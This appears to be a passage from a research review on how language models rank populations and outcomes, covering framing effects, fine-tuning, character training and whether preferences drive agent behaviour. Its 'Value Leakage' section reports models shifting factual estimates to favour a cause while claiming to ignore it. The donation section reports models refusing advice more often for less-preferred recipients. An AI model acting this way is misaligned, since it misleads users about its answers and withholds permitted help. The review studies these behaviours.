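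A persona prompt such as "You are Joe Biden" asks a model to predict what Biden would prefer, so the low correlation between the Sanders and Trump personas reflects successful prediction and doesn't suggest that the model's own ranking is unstable. Deployment contexts are harder to classify. Telling a model that it works for a hospital gives it a reason to recommend what serves the hospital's patients, but no reason to rank two possible futures differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context shifts a model's preferences between countries. To test whether utilities and exchange rates also shift, the paper fits separate utilities in each context to 50 outcomes, including one death averted or one life-year added in each of seven regions.

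Adding a neutral answer also changes the question slightly, because it lets a model decline to rank. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to compare lives in different countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint and a five-point scale with one. It found a hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale, as Mazeika and colleagues had, but much more uniform scores on the five-point scale. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that models hold strong preferences between nationalities, because the midpoint, like an "equal" option, is also a safe answer.

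### Framing a choice between populations

No one has tested how language models trade population size against welfare, so the effect of framing on these choices is unknown. Population theory does establish which changes in wording or context should matter.

| Change of wording | Should the ranking change? |
|---|---|
| Options in the other order, or in another language | No |
| "90% of lives are happy" or "10% of lives are unhappy" | No, if every life is one or the other |
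| "99,000 more people" or "99,000 fewer people" | No, if both versions describe the same two populations |
| Saving 100 people or creating 100 people | Yes, on person-affecting views, and possibly on others |
| "Which is better?" or "Which should the government choose?" | Possibly, if governments have special duties to existing people |
| "Answer as a health minister" | Not if the question is which population is better |

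Wording about gains and losses can change the question. "99,000 people will be lost" suggests that those people already exist, which would turn a choice about creating people into one about saving them. "The population will be smaller by 99,000" avoids this. A clean test would describe both populations in full and then state the difference from each side. Compared with 1,000 people at welfare 80, the alternative has 99,000 more people, with welfare 79 lower per person. Compared with 100,000 people at welfare 1, it has 99,000 fewer people, with welfare 79 higher per person.

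If a model gives extra weight to losses, it will favour whichever population serves as the point of comparison. Suppose this adds 0.3 to that population's utility, and the slope for size is 0.25. The estimated number of people at welfare 1 who match the small population will be 3.3 times too high when the small population is the point of comparison and 3.3 times too low when the large one is, an elevenfold difference. Averaging the utility gaps over both versions cancels the effect, just as averaging over both orders cancels a letter bias. But an agent that reads a budget proposal sees only one point of comparison, and its choice will depend on that one, so the average doesn't describe its behaviour in any single situation.

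### Noise, or no ranking apart from the question

On one reading of these results, a model has a stable ranking and wording adds noise to it. GPT-4o's high correlations support this reading, as do o3's relatively steady answers to the trolley problem and the 70B model's near-perfect choices when nothing counted against sparing people. Framing effects in people also support it, since someone whose answer to the disease problem depends on the wording may still have firm views about whether 600 deaths are worse than 400.

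On the other reading, a model has no ranking until a question prompts one, and each wording produces its own. Psychologists have said much the same about human preferences. This reading fits the effects that consistently push in one direction, since random noise would tend to cancel out over many questions. These effects include the differences of 28 to 66 points between lives saved and lives lost, the hundredfold changes in compensation, and the hierarchy of countries that mostly disappears when a neutral answer is available.

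If wording only adds noise, most reversals should involve outcomes that are nearly tied, and utilities fitted to one wording should predict choices under another almost as well as under their own. If each wording produces its own ranking, those utilities should be much less accurate under another wording, even for outcomes that are far apart. For example, suppose the utilities predict 92% of held-out choices under their own wording. Accuracy of 90% under a new wording would favour noise, while 70% would favour separate rankings, provided that each wording still gave a good fit by itself.

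Wording probably changes some rankings but not others. Models seem to keep the same order across wordings when one outcome is much better, but the rate at which they trade one good for another depends partly on the wording. Population theories mostly disagree about those rates. A size exponent estimated from one wording is therefore only one value from a range of unknown width, and repeating the fit under ten or twenty equivalent wordings would show how wide the range is.

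## Whether training changes the rankings

A chat model could acquire its ranking at any of several stages of training. Pre-training comes first and produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models rated highly. If rankings come mostly from pre-training, models from different developers should have similar rankings, because they learn from much the same text. Developers have more direct control over any rankings that come from the later stages.

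### Where a ranking comes from

Mazeika and colleagues compared models' fitted utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional. They found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, and conjecture that the cause is extensive pre-training on overlapping data.

Part of the trend may come from better measurement. Suppose two models have identical underlying utilities, but only 60% of the variation in each fitted list reflects them and the rest is error. The two lists will have a correlation of 0.6, or 0.95 if the share is 95%. Larger models answer more consistently, so their fitted utilities would look more alike even if the underlying rankings hadn't converged.

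The models were also all chat models, so the similarity could come from similar fine-tuning. The similarity does not show that the models share a population axiology, since highly correlated rankings can have very different size exponents.

Comparing a base model with its chat version is a more direct test. Ajayi and colleagues did this for GLM-4.5, using outcomes that improve step by step. Strict monotonicity was 10.1% for the base model and 79.5% for the chat-trained hybrid with reasoning off. At first sight, chat training made the preferences far more coherent.

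However, they scored the base model by the probability it gave each letter, and the chat model by the letter it chose at temperature 0. A chat model that answers "A" gets the same score whether its probability of "A" is 97% or 94%, so small dips don't show up in its score. If the base model's probabilities went into its curves unrounded, dips of the same size would count as failures.

The direction of the base model's preferences is also unclear. Ajayi and colleagues describe its trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which would mean that it chose outcomes less often as they improved. But they also say that their trend test detects only increases, and it was significant for 87.4% of the base model's curves. Asking the base model to compare two steps of the same ladder would help resolve this, but they lacked the hardware at the time. The comparison between the base and chat-trained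 models is therefore weak evidence about whether chat training creates a ranking or only changes how a model answers this kind of question.

Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for moral foundations, such as care and fairness, in models' internal activations. It found that these concepts emerge during pre-training and that later training selectively rewires them. This fits the conjecture about pre-training, but a model can have a concept of harm without a fixed exchange rate between harms.

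*Value Drifts* (2025) found that, after supervised fine-tuning, three methods of preference optimisation barely changed the stances that small Llama models took on topics such as abortion. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning matters more than preference optimisation, at least with the two popular preference datasets in the study. Datasets in which the better and worse answers differed more in their values might have a larger effect.

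### Rewriting a ranking with simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a ranking deliberately. They fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly brings together a representative group of people, selected by lot, to deliberate on a public question. The simulated version worked as follows:

1. They took 373 outcomes and prepared 12,746 forced-choice questions about them, out of 69,378 possible pairs.
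2. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and state. They assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans at random.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered the question as each of the six people. If four chose outcome A, the target probability p for A was 4/6, or about 0.67.
4. They trained the small model on 10,196 of the questions and kept the other 2,550 for testing.

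The training minimises a cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the targets:

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

For each question, the loss is lowest when P(A) equals p and P(B) equals 1 − p. If p is 0.67, a model that answers "A" 67% of the time has a loss of 0.64, while one that answers "A" 90% of the time has a loss of 0.84. The model therefore learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won.

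A second term in the loss protects the model's other abilities. It is the squared distance between the hidden states (the internal activations at each layer) of the new and original models on ordinary instruction-following text.

The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6% after training. However, the test questions were new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen in training. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could do well by learning the assembly's order for those 373 outcomes. Testing it on outcomes left out of training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

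The model's preferences over US policies became visibly less biased, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence of significant generalisation. But they measured those preferences with the same kind of forced choice. The hidden-state term also discourages changes elsewhere, because any change in the model's activations on ordinary text adds to the loss. A model that followed the assembly only when the prompt contained "Option A" and "Option B" would satisfy both parts of the training.

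Open questions provide a small check on this. The model's free-text answer matched the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues regard this agreement as mostly preserved. The free-text answers may have only partly followed the new ranking, or fine-tuning may have made the model slightly worse at answering open questions. The results show that a developer can easily change a model's forced choices, but not that a new ranking has replaced the old one throughout the model.

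### What training on risk shows

Research on attitudes to risk has tested more thoroughly whether a trained preference carries over to new situations. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and found that all were risk-averse. They then fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets precisely. Their utility function describes risk aversion with a single number, much as the size exponent does for populations.

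The examples for such training can be generated from a formula, without collecting human answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 400 examples for each type of agent, each using the choice that would maximise an explicit utility function.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". It also specified a utility function under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. The teacher was a copy of the model with this constitution in its prompt. The student, without the constitution, wrote responses to open-ended situations, and the training moved its word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of these situations was a two-option menu with numerical probabilities,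 so the student had not trained on the format of the forced-choice test.

The experiments compared character training with training directly on answers in the test's format, using two Gemma and two Qwen models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Some altered versions of the test embedded the choice in a longer task or required the model to act through a tool. On four altered tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on answers. This comparison somewhat favors character training because it uses the best of twelve constitutions. On the Gemma models, training on answers worked as well as character training or better.

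The failures are at least as informative for population rankings. When models trained on answers had no menu to choose from, they often reproduced their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, so it had learned to avoid risk but not how much to avoid it.

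Dhoot and colleagues also tested choices about saving lives. In the Gemma models, risk aversion carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives. The weaker effect isn't necessarily a failure, since the constitution describes caution about "the resources under my control", which don't include lives. It is more worrying that training a model to be careful with money affected choices about lives at all. If the same curve applied to lives, with one life in place of one dollar, an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody would be worth as much as saving 38 people for certain, rather than 50.

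All four models also came to favor short-term rewards more strongly, which was not a goal of the training. A shift like that might affect how a model weighs present people against future ones. Developers who train a model for an unrelated purpose would therefore have reason to measure its population ranking before and after.

### Training on a population theory

A similar experiment could show whether training can change a model's population axiology. A researcher would fine-tune one copy of a model on choices that follow the total view, another on choices that follow the average view, and a third on the original model's own answers to the same questions. The third copy would show how much fine-tuning itself changes the model. The researcher would then test all three copies on questions in a different form.

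Suppose the first copy learns only to choose the larger population, or the happier one if they are the same size. It would still agree with the total view on 178 (94%) of the 190 pairs formed from the 20 populations used earlier to estimate the size exponent. Its accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind would therefore be high even if it had not learned to multiply size by welfare, so the test needs questions in a different form.

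Other questions can separate this shortcut from the total and average views:

| Test | Total view | Average view | "Choose the larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 80, or 1,000 at 5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people at 80: add 100 at 1, or nobody | add | nobody | add |
| 1,000 people at 80: add 100 at −10, or nobody | nobody | nobody | add |
| 1,000 people at −100: add 1,000 at −80, or nobody | nobody | add | add |

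The last test is especially useful because the added people suffer, so the total view now favours the smaller population. If the training included only happy lives, a copy that chose the smaller population would have applied the total view to a kind of case absent from its training. The original model might make the same choice, so the comparison with the third copy matters. The researcher could also replace the numbers with short portraits of people's lives, or ask for a written recommendation.

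Character training would be worth trying alongside the forced choices. Its constitution might include "I think one population is better than another if it contains more welfare in total." A model that has read about the total view could use that knowledge in unfamiliar cases. But it might only be imitating a supporter of the theory, and the imitation might fade. To test whether the change lasts, one could run ordinary chat training afterwards and measure the size exponent again.

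If neither method carried over to the new questions, that would not prove the original ranking is fixed, because a larger model or more training might give a different result. Dhoot and colleagues found that the Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of training and then changed sharply.

### Whose ranking

Someone has to choose the target for any such training. Mazeika and colleagues point out that if developers don't choose, models will keep whatever values they pick up by default. This is a good reason to examine those values, but it doesn't show that a citizen assembly's values should replace them.

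Their simulated assembly also depended on many decisions by its designers. All the citizens were American. The designers instructed simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. The citizens voted separately, without the discussion that is the main point of a real assembly. And because one language model played every citizen, its own ranking may have influenced the target.

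Surveying real people would remove the last problem, but a model trained on their answers would also learn their less defensible judgments, such as the preference that Caviola and colleagues found for adding suffering people to a miserable world. Future people, whose existence may depend on the ranking, can't take part in a survey.

Majority voting can also produce a cyclic target even when every voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose an assembly has three members, who follow the total view, the average view and the elitist view from Eckersley's example. In the mere-addition test, each of the three attractive answers wins by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A model that matched these votes perfectly would have cyclic preferences, and a Thurstonian model with equal variances would give all three populations the same utility.

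A developer could train a model to rank populations only where the main theories agree, such as preferring the happier of two populations of the same size. Where the theories disagree, the model could learn to explain the disagreement and ask the user which view to apply. A forced-choice test would give the model no credit for asking, so measuring the result would require a test that lets it decline to choose.

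## Whether the rankings guide what a model does

In a forced choice, a model only has to name an option. An agent drafting a health budget reads documents, follows instructions and enters figures without anyone asking which population it prefers. Its ranking might still influence those figures, or it might have no effect unless someone asks the model to choose.

A model can also hold information about which option is better without using it. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), which tested agents in two environments, Grid and WebShop, a simple probe could read the relative value of actions for the task (not their moral value) from the agents' internal activations, but the agents didn't reliably act on this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap, in which models that agree with moral frameworks on a dilemma benchmark can behave destructively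 as autonomous agents with conflicting goals.

### Choices that match the ranking

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models follow their fitted utilities when they answer in their own words. One question asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and the share rose with capability.

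This shows that the ranking extends beyond answers given as the letter A or B. The score may understate the agreement, since naming a close second counts as a failure. But the model is still only stating a preference, with no real painting at stake. A model that favoured the most famous painting in both formats would also score well, whether or not it had anything like a value system.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models first rated their motivation for each task in separate sessions. They then chose between pairs of tasks and had to carry out the one they chose. When a model picked the same task both times it faced a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other. This links the ratings to which work a model takes on, but it doesn't show a link to what the model brings about in the world.

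Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible recipients of donations. Rankings from these pairwise choices agreed closely with rankings that the models gave directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The researchers then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations:

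| Behaviour | Link with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should donate to | correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | more refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | two models slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, two no clear link |
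| Agent tasks to win money for a recipient | no significant effect in any model |

The results for advice are the strongest evidence that a ranking can matter to users, who may not know it exists. However, asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, so a high correlation isn't surprising. Refusing is less similar to stating a preference, but the ranking may not cause the refusals. A model might both rank a recipient low and decline to discuss donating to it because the recipient is controversial.

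The preferences had very little effect on the quality of the work. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy on the reading questions rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

The agent tasks could easily have missed an effect that small. Slama and colleagues paired the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients with 53 general tasks and 16 security challenges, and ran each combination five times. That gives 1,325 general-task runs for each group of recipients. If about half the runs succeeded, the experiment would miss a true difference of 4 percentage points nearly half the time.

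### Lives as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman ran a larger test of whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used the same seven models whose choices a fitted ranking had predicted well. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The researchers told the model that its work would be entered in a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes from the forced choices, such as saving 1,000 lives.

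Each comparison used two versions of a prompt, one where the prize was an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and one where it was an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a change in quality. The table leaves out ties.

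| First prompt, compared with second | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try harder, no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while telling the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of them. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes ended in a tie, so the effect on a typical piece of writing is even closer to zero than one would infer from the 51.2% figure. A wider gap in utility didn't reliably help, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

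One possible explanation is that the models were already doing their best. This is unlikely, because the instruction to try harder gave better results than a prompt that the high-ranked outcomes failed to beat. But the instruction may partly have changed the style of the writing. The essays became about 17 words longer and the incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces. On coding problems, the success rate was 57.7% with high-ranked prizes, 59.5% with low-ranked prizes and 57.3% with no prize. This is weak evidence because, according to *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's post about the study, urging the models to do their best didn't raise their coding scores either.

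The models may also not have believed the offer. When a reader of the post suggested this, Ackerman replied that the work did change when the same kind of prompt described a harmful outcome, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is weaker evidence than the second, because a model trained not to help with bioweapons may write a worse essay whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that the sponsor exists.

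Another problem is that a low-ranked outcome is not necessarily a bad one. In three of the four sets of outcomes, every prize saves somebody. DeepSeek V3.2's lowest-ranked prize in the religion set, for example, is saving one Hindu. A model acting to save lives would try to win that prize too, and if it had no reason to limit its effort, it would write equally well for one life or 1,000. But such a model should have written better for 1,000 lives than for no prize, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of this.

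Political policies are different because a model may have a preference against some of them. All seven models ranked measures such as a national abortion ban or mass deportation near the bottom. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this result entirely to the policies, and thinks the models did worse work for policies they ranked low rather than better work for those they ranked high. A ranking might therefore affect behaviour mainly by making a model less willing to help.

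### When the answer settles the outcome

In the writing tasks, a model can bring about the outcome it prefers only indirectly, by writing a better essay than unknown rivals. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) gave models a more direct way. The prompts asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts swapped the causes.

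If a model ignored the bet, its estimate would land on the good side of the threshold half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while stating that they were ignoring the bet.

This is good evidence that the consequences of an answer can change it, even against the user's wishes. It is weaker evidence that a fitted ranking was responsible, because the prompt labelled the causes "good" and "bad". The bias also doesn't clearly grow with the importance of the outcome. It was at or near its highest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

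An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a ranking guides what a model does. They told three models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The models made more attempts for recipients they reported liking more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than twenty recipients, so the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance.

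### A population choice inside a task

None of these experiments involves a decision about who will live. Measuring writing quality is a poor substitute, because an agent could write every report equally well and still recommend the smaller population each time, and it would affect the world through those recommendations. Setting a budget is more like the giraffe estimate than the essay competition, since the figure an agent enters can determine the outcome.

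A closer test would hide a population choice in an allocation task. Suppose an agent has to complete the plans for a remote habitat whose inhabitants will all be born there. One design supports 1,000 people with a lifetime welfare of 80 each, and the other supports more people with a welfare of 40 each. The details are in separate files, the costs are equal, and the user doesn't mention population size or quality of life. The researcher varies the size of the second population and records the size at which the agent switches to it.

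The size exponent from the forced choices predicts when the agent should switch. With an exponent of 0.5, the agent should switch when the second population passes 4,000. If it switches at 2,000 instead, it isn't acting on the ranking that the researcher recovered.

The test needs a control like the instruction to try harder. In some runs, the user would ask for the greatest total welfare, which would show whether the agent can find the numbers and act on them. The researcher should also separately count the runs in which the agent asks the user to decide.

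A habitat assignment is unusual, and a model may treat it as fiction. A budget decision between treating sick newborns and funding fertility treatment would be more realistic. It would test whether the agent gives less weight to creating people than to helping existing ones, but fertility treatment also benefits would-be parents, which would complicate the result.

Even a perfect match between the plans and the forced choices would be only a correlation. To test for a causal link, the researcher could fine-tune copies of the model toward different exponents and check whether their plans changed accordingly.

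### Values, a character or patterns in text

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rankings as the model's values. They argue that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, rather than merely parroting opinions. If they are right, an agent should design the habitat according to the same exponent as in its forced choices, whether or not anyone asks for its preference, and the match should be closer in more capable models.

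A second interpretation is that the ranking belongs to a character the model plays. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, argues that it is useful to think of chat models as role-playing. The usual character is a helpful assistant, who would write a good essay whatever the prize, so this interpretation predicts Zhou and Ackerman's null result. It also fits the finding that calling a model "world-class" changed its work more than offering to save lives did. Wang and colleagues found that models' preferences between questions depended strongly on how helpful an answer could be and how much harm it might do, as one would expect of an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless.

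If this interpretation is right, giving the model a different character should change its forced choices and its habitat plans together. But a character may be hard to replace. Slama and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' value orientations stayed stable under many different persona prompts. A character that never changes would be much the same as values to someone who relies on an agent.

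The third interpretation is that the rankings reflect patterns in the training text. Slama and colleagues think their own results probably come from learned associations rather than the pursuit of goals. Such associations could produce consistent rankings and advice that matches them, because both resemble text in which people compare causes. The same associations could have little effect on how well a model answers a reading question. If this interpretation is right, an agent's habitat plans would match its forced choices only when the task resembled an explicit comparison, and moving the same numbers from a paragraph to a spreadsheet might change the result.

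Slama and colleagues offer another explanation for their weak results: training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work. In that case, the preferences should have more influence in models with less of this training, or in tasks where it is unclear what would help the user. The habitat plan is such a task, because the user hasn't said whether numbers or quality of life matter more.

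The writing experiment is evidence against the first interpretation, at least in its strong form, in which a model works towards whatever it ranks highly. Simple association can't easily explain the giraffe estimates, because Claude models moved their figures up or down over many steps, depending on which side of the threshold would help the good cause. The models seem to pursue an outcome within a single answer. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue the same values elsewhere, and a character who wants the good cause to win would behave in the same way.
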